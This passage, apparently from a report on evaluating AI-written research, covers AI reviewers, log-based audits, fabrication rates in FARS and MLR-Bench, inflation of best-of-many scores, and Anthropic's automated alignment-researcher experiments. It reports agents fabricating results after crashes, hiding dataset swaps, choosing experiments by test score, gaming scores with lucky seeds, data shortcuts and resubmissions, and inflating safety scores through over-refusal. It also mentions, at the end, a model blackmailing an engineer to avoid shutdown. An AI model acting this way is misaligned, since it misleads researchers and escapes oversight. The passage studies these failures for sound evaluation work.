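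Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, got a different result with newer models. Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder each reviewed the same five AI-written papers twice, seeing only the papers. Gemini's scores averaged 5.4 out of 10, and Muse Wonder's averaged 4.1. They differed most on a paper about temperature forecasts. Gemini gave it 6 both times and asked for minor revisions, while Muse Wonder gave it 4 both times and once recommended rejection.

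Gemini's two scores for a paper differed by 0.4 points on average and Muse Wonder's by 0.6, so each model was fairly consistent. The gap between the models was more than twice as large. Scoring a paper again with the same model therefore misses most of the uncertainty, and five papers are too few to show which model was more accurate.

### How authors and reviewers adapt to each other

All of these tests measure reviewers at one moment, but authors learn over time what reviewers reward. Liu and colleagues modeled this process mathematically. In their model, authors choose between research designed to get accepted and exploratory research whose reception is less certain. Reviewers choose between relying on quick signs of merit and checking carefully. Both people and AI systems can use any of these strategies.

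Let *x* be the share of authors who aim for acceptance and *y* the share of reviews that rely on quick signs. The benefit of each shortcut, compared with the alternative, is:

Author's benefit from aiming for acceptance = α + β*y*

Reviewer's benefit from relying on quick signs = γ + κ*x*

In the case that worries Liu and colleagues, α and γ are negative, so neither writing for acceptance nor reviewing superficially is worthwhile when everyone else is careful. But β and κ are positive and large enough to reverse this when others take these shortcuts. Superficial reviewing makes writing for acceptance more rewarding, and many such papers add to reviewers' workload, which makes superficial reviewing more tempting.

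Suppose that α = −2, β = 5, γ = −3 and κ = 5. Authors gain from aiming for acceptance once more than 40% of reviews are superficial, and reviewers gain from superficial reviewing once more than 60% of authors aim for acceptance. A field that starts below both thresholds moves towards exploratory research and careful review, while one that starts above both moves towards acceptance-oriented papers and superficial review, and no individual can gain by changing course alone. If AI then makes acceptance-oriented papers easier to produce and raises α to −1, the authors' threshold falls from 40% to 20%. In a field where 30% of reviews are superficial, authors would start to aim for acceptance even though no reviewer had changed.

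The numbers here are invented. Liu and colleagues also use illustrative values and don't forecast what will happen to any real conference. BadScientist and the rewriting experiment give some reason to think that β is positive for AI reviewers. There is less evidence about κ, which could be small if a field recruits more reviewers or makes claims easier to check. The model also implies that a temporary programme of careful audits, or of rewards for good reviewing, could have a lasting benefit if it moved a field back across the boundary between the two outcomes.

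### Where an AI reviewer is good enough

Human reviewing is slow and labor-intensive. NeurIPS needed more than 8,000 reviewers in 2021, and even then half of the acceptances might have gone to other papers. Ravideshik and Kejriwal got reviews from three models in 15 to 30 minutes per paper. An AI reviewer can also apply the same instructions to every paper, at any hour and without fatigue.

But consistency has a disadvantage. Cortes and Lawrence argue that if reviewers are going to make mistakes, some variety in those mistakes can be good, because it stops the system from always rejecting the same kind of paper. Variety also makes the system harder to exploit, because an agent that finds a weakness in one widely used AI reviewer can take advantage of it in every paper.

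AI reviewers also find real flaws, especially when they can see more than the manuscript. In Fujimura's study, Claude Opus 5.5 had the code and records for the first drafts of all five papers. It spent 20 to 73 minutes on each paper, reran each analysis and confirmed the reported numbers. Most of its 40 criticisms were about what the numbers meant. One draft claimed that a new kind of satellite data helped match wetlands with similar water patterns. The reviewer pointed out that the agent's own control tests, which included shuffling the satellite data, had produced changes just as large. The agent then rewrote the paper to say that it had not established any benefit from the new data.

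The agents accepted all 40 criticisms at least in part, which doesn't prove that all 40 were right. But anyone with the records can verify the one about the wetlands. Specific criticisms like this are the most useful thing an AI reviewer produces, because a person can check them quickly and ignore the bad ones, which isn't possible with a score of 6 out of 10. *Comparing LLM and human reviews of social science research* (Reinstein, Klotzbücher and Zhang, 2025) cites a similar proposal by Zhang and Abernethy to use language models to find critical problems instead of writing full reviews.

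Reinstein and colleagues also propose a better way to compare AI reviewers with people than matching accept-or-reject decisions. The Unjournal, an organisation that pays experts to evaluate research in public, already had human evaluations of 59 papers. The researchers planned to have GPT-5 Pro rate the same papers on the same criteria, such as strength of evidence and rigour, and give a range of uncertainty for each rating. The model would also identify each paper's main claims and write a detailed review. A later stage would use papers whose human evaluations were not yet public, so that the model could not have seen them. The comparison would show where AI and expert judgements differ, although the experts can be wrong too. Tests with planted errors avoid that problem because the errors are known in advance.

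On current evidence, an AI reviewer that reads only the manuscript is good enough to give an author feedback on a draft or to suggest which papers a person should read first. Mistakes in these uses do little harm, as long as someone still checks a sample of the papers it ranks lowest. It isn't good enough to certify a result. It also isn't good enough to compare research agents, since Claude Code scored well above the more accurate Codex when only the manuscripts were reviewed. Given the code and logs, an AI reviewer can do more, such as rerun an analysis and compare the numbers with the text, but a person should confirm any finding that affects an important decision.

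As with replication forecasters, a high score means little if the agent could use the same reviewer to revise its paper. A different reviewer that had the full records and played no part in the drafting would provide better evidence.

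## Checking that the reported experiments were run and support the text

A research agent can keep a complete record of its work, including the code, the data, the model's answers and a log of every command. A reviewer can use these records to check whether the numbers in a paper came from the experiment the paper describes.

### Tracing each claim to its source

The check has five steps:

1. List every claim that the experiment is supposed to support, including those in the abstract and the description of the method.
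2. Trace each number to the file that holds it, the log entry for the run that produced the file, and the line of code that calculated it.
3. Set the saved results aside and rerun the code on a clean machine, with only the software that the paper lists.
4. Compare the new numbers with the reported ones, using a tolerance chosen in advance.
5. Read the code next to the methods section and note where they differ.

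Suppose the agent behind the invented honesty paper submits a longer version. It now says it repeated the training three times, and it adds a comparison with a model trained on ordinary dialogues. An auditor checks the table of results and the description of the training:

| Claim in the paper | Where she looks | What she finds |
|---|---|---|
| Before training, 38% of the 400 prompts get a false answer | Saved answers | 152 false answers, or 38% |
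| After training, 20% do, averaged over three training runs | Saved answers from all three runs | 20%, 27% and 31%, an average of 26% |
| After training on ordinary dialogues, 36% do | Log of the comparison run | The run crashed and saved no answers |
| The training used 2,000 dialogues | Training script | A line left over from testing keeps only the first 200 |

The first figure is correct. The 20% is real too, but it comes from the best of the three runs. Nothing supports the 36%, which first appears in a draft the agent wrote after the crash.

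She then reruns the code. *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioral sciences* (Miske, Abatayo et al., 2026) counted a claim as approximately reproduced if every effect came within 15% of the reported value and every p-value within 0.05. For a reported 20%, that allows 17% to 23%. Her three new training runs average 25%, so the claim fails this test. But the individual runs ranged from 20% to 31%, and two sets of three honestly reported runs could easily differ by five points. The saved answers are better evidence, because an average calculated from them should match the paper exactly.

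Rerunning the script would not reveal the missing dialogues, because it drops 1,800 of them every time. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the problem more generally. Generated code can run without errors while implementing the wrong algorithm, which only the last step catches.

The audit also depends on accurate records, and an agent that writes its own log can falsify it. *FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system with some protection against this. A separate program hands the agent one task at a time, keeps the record of progress, and saves each task's output as soon as the agent finishes. Usage records from the compute provider would also help, because an auditor could check them for the processor time a reported training run should have used.

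### How often AI-written papers fail

Gemini and Claude rated papers by the FARS system far above those of four rival systems. In its first public deployment, FARS wrote 166 machine-learning papers at about $1,120 each, and its developers kept the failures. In March and April 2026, 55 volunteers wrote 282 reviews of 140 of these papers. The volunteers had each paper's code, logs and raw output, and were asked to check the text against them for eight kinds of failure.

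The instructions distinguished violations from ordinary weaknesses. A violation meant deception or a contradiction between the paper and its records, such as a table that doesn't match the log. Misspelled author names and differences that disappear after rounding didn't count as violations.

Reviewers recorded a violation in 47 reviews (17%), covering 39 papers (28%). Many more had milder complaints, and 124 reviews (44%) described at least one of the eight failures:

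| Failure | Reviews that describe it | How many of those recorded a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Biased experimental design, such as an unequal comparison | 64 | 22 |
| Numbers or statements that contradict each other | 37 | 19 |
| Empty or overconfident writing | 31 | 4 |
| Methods or baselines that don't exist or don't match the code | 22 | 20 |
| Fabricated or untraceable results | 21 | 16 |
| Invented or misused references | 16 | 13 |
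| Errors in mathematics or logic | 7 | 3 |
| False claims of novelty | 5 | 1 |

FARS already had a version of the audit built in. Before drafting, one of its agents linked each main claim to the experiment that supported it, and the system later compared the paper's numbers with the source files. More than a quarter of the papers still had a violation, so a system's own checks aren't enough.

Tang and colleagues also found that reviewers recorded a violation in 44% of the reviews that gave the lowest rating and in only 2% of those that gave a 6, the highest rating any paper received. They interpret this as a sign that integrity problems mostly affect the weakest work. But a reviewer who finds a fabricated table will presumably lower the score, so the pattern doesn't show that papers that look good are free of violations.

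The true rate could be higher than 28%, because 45 of the papers had only one reviewer, who may have missed problems. On one of the better papers, rated 6, 6 and 4, only one of the three reviews raised concerns about the records. The reviewers weren't fully independent. Two of those named are also authors of the FARS paper, and three quarters of the reviews were written with some help from a language model, mostly for polishing and summarising.

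An older test, *MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), had much worse results. It had Claude Code, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, carry out experiments for ten machine-learning projects. In eight of the ten, the reported results came from synthetic or placeholder data. Often this happened after a program crashed or software wouldn't install. The agent made up plausible numbers and carried on, even when it had been told not to fabricate results.

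Expert readers caught some of this from the text alone. One noticed that random guessing should have scored about 0.5 but the paper reported 0.65. The AI judge, which could read the code and logs, found more cases. Rerunning the code might not have found them, because any script in the repository that made up data would make up the same data again.

Ten projects is a very small sample, and the model dates from February 2025. Current agents seem to fabricate less, but Zhang and colleagues found a wide gap between Codex and Kimi Code, which suggests that the amount of fabrication depends on the agent.

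Access to the code doesn't make an AI judge reliable, either. *MLR-Bench* used two judges to compare its own agent with The AI Scientist v2, a later version of Sakana's system. On soundness, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave The AI Scientist v2 an average of 5.0 out of 10 and the *MLR-Bench* agent 2.0, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave them 2.4 and 5.6. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had also run the *MLR-Bench* agent's experiments, so it was partly judging its own work.

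### Faults that reading the paper won't reveal

Fabrication is fairly easy to recognise in the logs. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) looked for subtler faults in The AI Scientist v2 and Agent Laboratory, another open-source research system. They invented a task that neither system could have seen in training. A hidden rule sorts sequences of coloured shapes into two groups, and the system has to develop a method that learns the rule.

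Luo and colleagues first tested whether the systems chose easy benchmarks. They let each system pick four of 20 datasets, whose difficulty they knew but did not reveal. Agent Laboratory took the first four on the list, whichever datasets those were, in 82% of the 945 runs in which it made a choice. The AI Scientist v2 chose evenly across the levels of difficulty, but when it could see the best previous score on each dataset, the share of its choices from the easiest group rose from 18% to 47%.

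To test for data leakage, where information about the test answers gets into training, the researchers secretly changed 20% or 30% of the test labels at random. Random changes can't be predicted, so a legitimate method should score no higher than about 80% or 70%. Neither system showed leakage, but The AI Scientist v2 reported between 97% and 100% in four of its 20 runs because it had replaced the dataset with a smaller or synthetic one. Its papers didn't always say so. Agent Laboratory did the same in two of 20 runs and disclosed it in neither. Without that disclosure, a reader would see an excellent score on a named benchmark and not know that the system had used different data.

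The systems also chose their measures of success rather arbitrarily. Luo and colleagues offered them two equally good measures. When the instructions listed one of these first, Agent Laboratory reported that measure alone in all 20 runs. When the other was listed first, it reported both in 17 of 20 runs. The order affected the choice more than which measure made the results look better, so the systems were choosing carelessly rather than cherry-picking.

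The last test checked whether the systems used test scores to select which experiment to report. A machine-learning researcher should choose between methods using training and validation data, and save the test data for one final measurement. Luo and colleagues gave each system five finished experiments to choose from, then reversed the order of the test scores and changed nothing else. Before the reversal, The AI Scientist v2 never chose the experiment with the worst training and validation results. When that experiment had the best test score, the system chose it in 49% of 200 trials. For Agent Laboratory, the share rose from 1% to 10%. The paper would report only the chosen experiment, with the test score the system had used to choose it.

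Luo and colleagues then measured how much the records help an auditor. For each fault they collected 200 projects, half with the fault and half without, and planted faults where too few had occurred naturally. An AI auditor (Gemini 2.5 Flash) judged each project from the paper alone and again with the logs and code:

| Fault | Caught, paper only | False alarms, paper only | Caught, with logs and code | False alarms, with logs and code |
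|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor benchmark choice | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Misused measure | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Selection after the fact | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |
| Overall | 47% | 44% | 78% | 30% |

Overall accuracy rose from 51%, about chance, to 74%. The likelihood ratio of an alarm rose from about 1.1 with the paper alone, which made it almost useless, to 2.6 with the records.

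That is an improvement, but a ratio of 2.6 is still modest. Suppose 28 of every 100 papers are faulty, the share in which FARS's reviewers found a violation. The auditor would flag about 44 papers, half of them wrongly, and six of the 56 it passed would be faulty. A person would have to confirm each flag, which is feasible because the auditor also gives an explanation that can be compared with the log.

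The result could understate how well today's auditors would do, since Gemini 2.5 Flash was a small, fast model even in 2025. It could also overstate it, because each prompt named the fault to look for, and a real auditor has to think of the fault first. When Luo and colleagues planted data leakage, they also edited the logs to match, and a fault that leaves no trace in the log would be harder to find. They recommend that journals and conferences require complete logs and code with every paper an AI system writes. If the agent also filed a plan before seeing any results, auditors could compare it with the log.

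### The human baseline

Most papers by people can't go through this audit because their authors don't share enough. In the SCORE programme, Miske and colleagues looked for the data behind 600 papers in the social and behavioural sciences. The Center for Open Science reports that data were available for 24%. The team tested 143 papers, rebuilding the datasets for some of them from public sources such as census records. It reproduced the results at least approximately for 74% of the papers tested and exactly for 54%.

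The outcome depended heavily on what the authors had shared. As mentioned earlier, 91% of papers with data and code reproduced approximately, compared with 38% of those with a rebuilt dataset. The rates for exact reproduction were 77% and 11%. Where there was data but no code, the analysts had to write their own from the text, and roughly three quarters of the papers reproduced approximately. When a rebuilt dataset gives a different result, it may mean only that the paper didn't explain its data preparation well enough.

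The 74% also leaves out the hundreds of papers that nobody could test. Only about 105 of the original 600 papers, or 17.5%, have been shown to reproduce.

The 26% of human papers that failed and the 28% of FARS papers with a violation measure different things. Miske and colleagues checked whether the reported statistics followed from the dataset, so an author who had made up the whole dataset would have passed. FARS's reviewers also looked for invented references and misdescribed methods. It is fairer to compare how much of the underlying material was available. FARS's developers kept the code and logs for every paper, while Miske and colleagues could get both data and code for only about a fifth of theirs.

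### Agents that do the rerunning

Repeating someone else's analysis is slow, and much of the work is getting old software to run. Agents have become good at this. CORE-Bench, the best-known test, gives an agent a published paper's code and data with a short guide. The agent has to install the software, run the code and answer questions about the output. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) recorded scores of 36% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 27% for GPT-5 on the hardest version.

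By June 2026 the test had little room left to measure improvement. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best agent got all 39 tasks right on a corrected version, and several others missed only one. Better models explain only part of the rise. GPT-5 itself scored 85% on the corrected tasks when it ran in Codex, so the software around the model and the repaired questions made a large difference. Agents also scored between 84% and 100% on 19 new tasks, most of them from physics and engineering.

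Before the corrections, 20 of the 45 tasks allowed a shortcut, such as reading the answer from a results file already in the folder. An agent that does this when auditing a real paper will confirm whatever the paper reports, so the auditor sets the saved results aside in the third step of the audit.

An agent's confidence doesn't help in deciding which of its reruns to trust. Nadgir and colleagues asked five agents how sure they were after each task. The agents succeeded 93% of the time but gave an average confidence of 32%, and they were no more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. Having a person work with an agent is safer and still saves time. In a small randomised experiment on 20 papers, people with an agent finished about twice as fast as people without one.

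*AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) points out another limitation of CORE-Bench, which is that its papers come from a collection whose code already works. A high score therefore shows that an agent can reproduce a reproducible paper, but is little evidence of whether it would notice an irreproducible one. REPRO-Bench includes both kinds of paper and has agents grade how well the main findings reproduce. Agents still perform poorly on it.

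In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents could reproduce the results of 48 economics and political science papers without the original code. People had already reproduced all 48. One model extracted a description of the method from each paper and blanked out every number in its tables. An agent then received the description, the data and the empty tables, and wrote its own code to fill them in. They hid the numbers because agents in early trials often copied results they could see. They also checked whether agents had opened forbidden files or typed in a number without calculating it.

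A program then graded each number by how close it was to the original. A number within 2% got an A, within 20% a B, within 40% a C and within 60% a D. Anything further away, or with the wrong sign, got an E, and a missing number got an F.

Depending on the agent, between 75% and 91% of the regression coefficients had the right sign, while always guessing "positive" would have been right for 68%. More than 80% of the best agent's coefficients fell within 1.96 standard errors of the original. This tolerance is generous, since if the original paper reports an effect of 0.25 with a standard error of 0.1, anything from about 0.05 to 0.45 passes. These figures also exclude coefficients that an agent failed to produce, which made up 14% of the total for the best agent. Under the stricter letter grades, the best agents averaged an A or B on about 60% of tables.

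Since people had already reproduced all 48 papers, a mismatch didn't mean the published number was wrong. According to an AI model that compared the two sets of code, the most common cause was a gap in the paper's description. For example, one paper didn't say which value in the data stood for Democrats, so one agent guessed 100 and another correctly guessed 200. The model's diagnoses are rough, as human checkers confirmed only 33 of 49.

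An agent's results also vary by chance. When Kohler and colleagues ran the same agent on the same paper again, between 25% and 32% of the coefficients moved by more than 1.96 standard errors. One failed attempt by an agent is therefore weak evidence against a paper. It is more useful as a reason to compare the agent's program with the original line by line. For the honesty paper, a second agent working from the text would train on all 2,000 dialogues, and the comparison would reveal the line in the original that kept only 200.

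### A faithful rerun repeats a flawed design

The first version of the honesty paper counted every refusal in the model's favour. It could pass all five steps even though the model was no more honest than before.

FARS's reviews suggest that this is the more common problem. Reviewers found no violation in 101 of the 140 papers, but only 16 papers reached an average rating of 6, the threshold for acceptance, and 14 of those had a single reviewer. Reviewers criticized the experiments in 93% of all reviews, including every review that gave a 6. The usual complaints were that the experiments used too few datasets or that the result might not hold in other settings.

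Finding a flaw in the analysis requires analysing the data differently. In another part of SCORE, at least five independent analysts per paper reanalysed the data from 100 papers, each using a method they chose themselves. The Center for Open Science reports that 74% of these analyses led to the same conclusion as the original, but only 34% gave the same result within a narrow tolerance.

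## Telling a real improvement from one produced by repeated trying

An agent can run an experiment exactly as its paper describes and still mislead readers if the paper leaves out the 149 other experiments the agent ran. Anyone with the full logs can count the attempts, but it is harder to work out how much of the best score came from the method and how much from trying so many times.

### Why the best of many scores is too high

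A benchmark score reflects both how good a method is and luck. The test may contain questions that happen to suit the trained model, or training may have started from a favourable random seed (a number that fixes chance details such as the order of the data). On a test of 200 questions, the score of a model that would get 75% right in the long run typically differs from that by about 3 percentage points, because √(0.75 × 0.25 / 200) is about 0.03.

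Suppose an agent tries 150 methods, each with a true score of 75%, and each measured score has an independent random error of about 3 points. The measured scores will average about 75%, but the highest, which the agent reports, will be about 83%.

The expected excess is the size of the noise multiplied by a number that depends only on how many methods the agent tried. For 150 attempts that number is about 2.65, which gives an excess of about 8 points:

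| Equally good methods tried | Average excess in the top score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 5 | 3.5 points |
| 20 | 5.6 points |
| 150 | 7.9 points |
| 1,000 | 9.7 points |

Going from one attempt to 20 inflates the score by 5.6 points, while going from 20 to 150 adds only another 2.3, so even a modest amount of unreported tuning matters.

The excess is often smaller in practice because the errors are not independent. If all 150 methods are tested on the same 200 questions, an easy set raises every score without favoring any one method. Near-copies of a method also tend to score too high or too low together.

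In a real search, some methods are also better than others. Suppose the true scores vary with a standard deviation of 4 points, on top of the 3 points of noise. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of 5 points, and the top one will be about 13 points above the average. On average, 16/25 of that lead (4² divided by 5²), or about 8.5 points, is real, and the other 4.8 points are luck.

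Testing the winner on new questions removes the exaggeration, because its luck on the first set doesn't carry over. With 200 new questions, the score still has an error of about 3 points, but it is as likely to be too low as too high. New questions don't remove the luck of the seed, however. A model from a lucky training run really is better than models trained the same way from other seeds, so it will do well on new questions too, but the next person to use the method can expect an ordinary model. Measuring the method therefore also requires retraining from new seeds.

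The agent also has to choose its finalist before running the fresh test. If it tests ten equally good finalists on the new questions and reports the best score, that score is again about 4.6 points too high on average.

### Many analyses of one experiment

An agent can also get many results from a single experiment by analysing the data in different ways. SCORE's robustness study gives some idea of how much results can vary this way, even though 74% of its reanalyses reached the original conclusion.

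Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland (2026), in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, report that 24% of the 504 reanalyses found no effect or an inconclusive result, and 2% found the opposite effect. The disagreements were spread widely across the 100 studies, each of which contributed one claim. All of a claim's analysts agreed with the original authors in only 34 cases, although more than half did in 80.

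The reanalyses also tended to find smaller effects. The average effect fell from 0.73 standard deviations in the original papers to 0.49 in the reanalyses, and the median fell from 0.43 to 0.35. This could happen if the original authors had tried several analyses and kept a favourable one. Aczel and colleagues point out that it could also happen if the new analysts leaned towards smaller effects, and their data can't separate the two explanations.

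Agreement was no more likely with larger samples or more expert analysts. The type of study seemed to matter, since nearly half of the claims from experiments held up in every reanalysis, compared with less than a third of those from observational data. This is mildly encouraging, because empirical alignment studies are mostly experiments. The results may understate how much analyses vary, because most claims had only five analysts, who had seen the original paper and might have copied its approach.

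Filing the analysis in advance and applying it to new data also removes the luck from this kind of choice, but it doesn't help if the analysis is biased towards one answer. In the invented honesty paper, counting every refusal as a success would make the model look more honest than it is on any set of prompts. An agent can run all the reasonable analyses in a few minutes, so a reviewer can ask for the whole range of results instead of one.

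### A score of 0.97 and what happened next

Anthropic has run two large experiments in which agents improved a score on an alignment problem, and both tested the winners further. The first, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026), gave nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 a problem called weak-to-strong supervision. People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In the experiment, a small model, the teacher, takes the people's place and labels training examples, many of them wrongly. A larger model, the student, learns from these labels, and the agents have to find a way to train it to outperform its teacher.

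The measure of success is performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

The ceiling is the score the student gets when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60% and the ceiling is 80%, a student that reaches 65% has a PGR of 0.25. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means the teacher's mistakes did not lower the student's score.

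The agents worked on predicting which of two chatbot replies people had preferred. Two of the researchers had already spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after a combined 800 hours of work over five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this effectively turned their test set into a validation set (data used to choose between methods), so the 0.97 is probably too high. Luck probably doesn't explain most of the gap, though, because the agents also found several quite different methods that scored between 0.62 and 0.93. The comparison with people is less convincing, since the researchers only tuned existing methods and had far fewer hours.

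The team then tested two of the agents' methods on mathematics and coding datasets, adjusting the settings but not the methods. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, the latter still about twice the human baseline. The second method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on code. It relied on the student's own untrained guesses, which were much poorer for code.

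The last test used Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic's production training system, and another dataset of preferences between chatbot replies. The best configuration the team tried gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic describes the method it tested as the agents' most effective, but according to the technical report, that method had scored 0.78 on the original task. The report gives no production result for the method that scored 0.97.

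One failed transfer is weak evidence that these methods don't work on large models. Wen and colleagues suspect they did a poor job of drawing out what Sonnet 4 already knew, having tried only one simple way. But the 0.97 isn't evidence that the methods work on large models. The report concludes that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the models and data they were developed on.

### Lucky seeds and other shortcuts

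Some of the agents' high scores had little to do with weak-to-strong supervision. In an extreme case, an agent trained many models from different random seeds, kept the one with the best test score, used it to train the next generation, and repeated the process. Each round added more of the bias described above.

Other agents found patterns in the data. On the mathematics task, the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so an agent could label the answers without using the teacher. On the coding task, an agent worked out which solutions came from the same language model and which of these groups were more often right. Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries, but none of the researchers had predicted them.

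Testing on new questions from the same source would reveal a lucky seed but not reliance on these patterns, because the most common answer is usually correct in a new sample too. Wen and colleagues had deliberately included harder problems from other sources, but methods that relied on the patterns still did well on them. Showing that a method depends on a pattern requires a dataset without that pattern.

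Limiting the number of submissions wasn't a practical solution, because it suppressed these tricks only when the limit was very tight, at around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. With looser limits, the agents used their submissions more carefully.

### Ten alignment failures

The second experiment, by Chen and colleagues in August 2026, had stronger protections. For each of ten failures, such as deception or giving in to jailbreaks, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each attempt trained a small open model for about 30 minutes. On each benchmark, the method's score was the share it closed of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result. The overall score was the geometric mean across three to five benchmarks, so a method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score zero.

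The agents knew which benchmarks counted but never saw the test questions. They submitted a trained model, and a separate evaluator tested it and returned only overall scores. Each failure also had a hidden benchmark, which file permissions prevented the agents from accessing.

Before training, an agent also had to write a short paper describing the method, the reasons for it and the data. The system froze this text before any results came in, and a monitor rejected the method if the code did something materially different. This prevents an agent from making up a theory to fit its result. It doesn't correct for luck, because the top score among 150 methods can still be due to chance even if every method was described in advance. But it leaves a complete list of attempts, so a reader can judge how much to discount the top score.

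In all ten cases, the top method on the scored benchmarks also beat the untrained model on the hidden one. This was a fair test because the hidden benchmark had played no part in choosing that method. The researchers then used the hidden benchmark to pick one of the leading methods for further testing, so it no longer counted as a test. For that, they used Petri audits, in which one model invents a scenario and talks to the model under test, and a judge scores the worst behaviour from 1 to 10. The chosen methods beat the untrained model for almost every failure and length of conversation. The gains also held when the team used the same methods to retrain models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. The original models had only 2 to 7 billion parameters, so even the larger ones were fairly small.

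This is good evidence that the agents found real improvements. It says less about whether the top method was better than the runners-up. For two failures, the researchers audited methods from different parts of the ranking (lower scores are safer):

| Position in the ranking | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
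| Around the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Getting to the middle of the ranking brought nearly all of the benefit. This could be because the rest of the climb was mostly luck or benchmark-specific tricks, or because the returns were real but diminishing. Four methods per failure are too few to tell which.

The use of several benchmarks seems to have been important. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a longer account of the same study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, describes a team of agents that worked on a single prompt-injection benchmark. Their best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two others that weren't used to develop it, the method closed 2.0% and −11.9%, which means it did worse than no training on the second. The 70.9% gain is too large to be noise, and the method would probably have passed a test on new questions from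 the same benchmark, even though it hadn't fixed the problem.

A similar experiment with jailbreaks gave much the same result, and also showed how easily refusals can inflate a score. On one benchmark, methods that failed a check because the model refused too many harmless requests closed 80.1% of the safety gap, while those that passed closed 28.6%. In the worst cases, the trained model answered only 6% of harmless requests. Real agents repeatedly produced methods with this problem, which the invented honesty paper also had.

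### The comparison with human researchers

Twenty-eight researchers with experience in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the ten failures, with up to eight hours for each idea. The team implemented the ideas as written, trained each with three seeds and scored them the same way as the agents' methods. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven failures.

The researchers could not revise their ideas, so any idea that failed the check on general abilities scored zero. The agents could change a method that failed and try again. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the check and scored above zero. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge biases it upwards.

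Anthropic's announcement makes the agents' advantage over people look larger than it needs to. It reports that on deception the agents closed 85% of the gap and people closed 20%. The agents' figure averages the best method from each of several runs, while the people's figure averages single attempts by six people. The announcement puts the agents' best method only 20% ahead of the best human one. Chen and colleagues conclude, more modestly, that agents can find many promising methods for people to refine.

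In another of the study's headline results, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of its safety gap, close to the released model's 72%. The weakness here is that the agent was optimising for the Petri audit itself, which had been an independent test in the main experiment, and the 65% was the best of more than 50 attempts.

A monitor read the records of all 1,601 methods from the main experiment and flagged 39 of them (2.4%) as cheating. In 26 of those, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a luckier score. One of these reruns reached the top three for its failure, but no flagged method became a reported result. The 2.4% covers only the cheating the monitor caught, which Anthropic thinks was most of it because the agents still tended to reveal their intentions in their reasoning.

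### How "capability preserved" can mislead

Making a model safer is easy if it doesn't have to stay useful, so the researchers also tested each trained model on general knowledge, school mathematics and instruction following. They rejected a method if the 95% confidence interval for any of these scores fell entirely below the untrained model's interval.

The instruction-following check used 200 prompts from a benchmark called IFEval. A model passes a prompt only if it obeys every instruction in it, such as a word limit. Suppose the model passes 75% of the prompts before safety training, with an interval of about 69% to 81%, and 65% afterward, with an interval of about 58% to 72%. The intervals overlap, so the check accepts the method, even though the model now fails ten more prompts in every hundred. The score would have to fall to about 62% before the check rejected the method.

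The study's appendix reports that instruction-following fell in all ten cases. For five of the failures, including deception and jailbreaks, it fell by 9.5 to 12 points. The check could detect only drops of more than roughly 11 to 13 points, so every method passed. In the reward-hacking case, the mathematics score also fell by 10 points and passed.

Chance is an unlikely explanation for these drops. If training had no effect on instruction-following, scores would fall in all ten cases about once in 1,000 tries, the same odds as ten coin tosses all landing tails. The cases aren't fully independent, though, because the ten failures shared five target models, and a lucky score for one untrained model would make every method trained on it look worse. The rule could also miss real drops, because two 95% intervals can overlap even when the difference between the scores is statistically significant.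 For a fall from 75% to 65%, an ordinary test gives a p-value of about 0.03.

Anthropic's announcement says the agents' fixes worked "without degrading capabilities". The results section of the longer account says the reported methods preserve general capability, and the paper says they "largely" preserve it. These statements are accurate if they mean only that the methods passed the capability check. Most readers will take them to mean that the models were as capable as before, but the appendix says the check "rules out a collapse rather than certifying that capability is unchanged".

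Failing to detect a drop is not evidence that there was none, because a smaller test has wider confidence intervals and is easier to pass. It is better to set the largest acceptable drop in advance, say 3 points, and accept a method only if the data rule out a larger one. With a baseline of 75%, that would take about 1,600 prompts instead of 200, or somewhat fewer if results are compared prompt by prompt.

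A loose check does more harm when an agent can try repeatedly. If safer models tend to be less useful, an agent seeking the highest safety score will drift towards the edge of what the check allows. In a week-long experiment on a 32-billion-parameter model, the check on refusals rejected any method whose interval lay entirely above a limit of 1.024 on the judge's scale. The winning method passed with an interval that started at exactly 1.024. With hundreds of submissions, some will pass by luck, and the winner is whichever passing submission has the best score.

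### Training on cases like the test

The agents in these studies never saw the test questions, but developers sometimes train a model on cases that closely resemble a test. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this in *Teaching Claude Why*. In their test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time when placed in fictional dilemmas where it could reach its goal by doing something seriously wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

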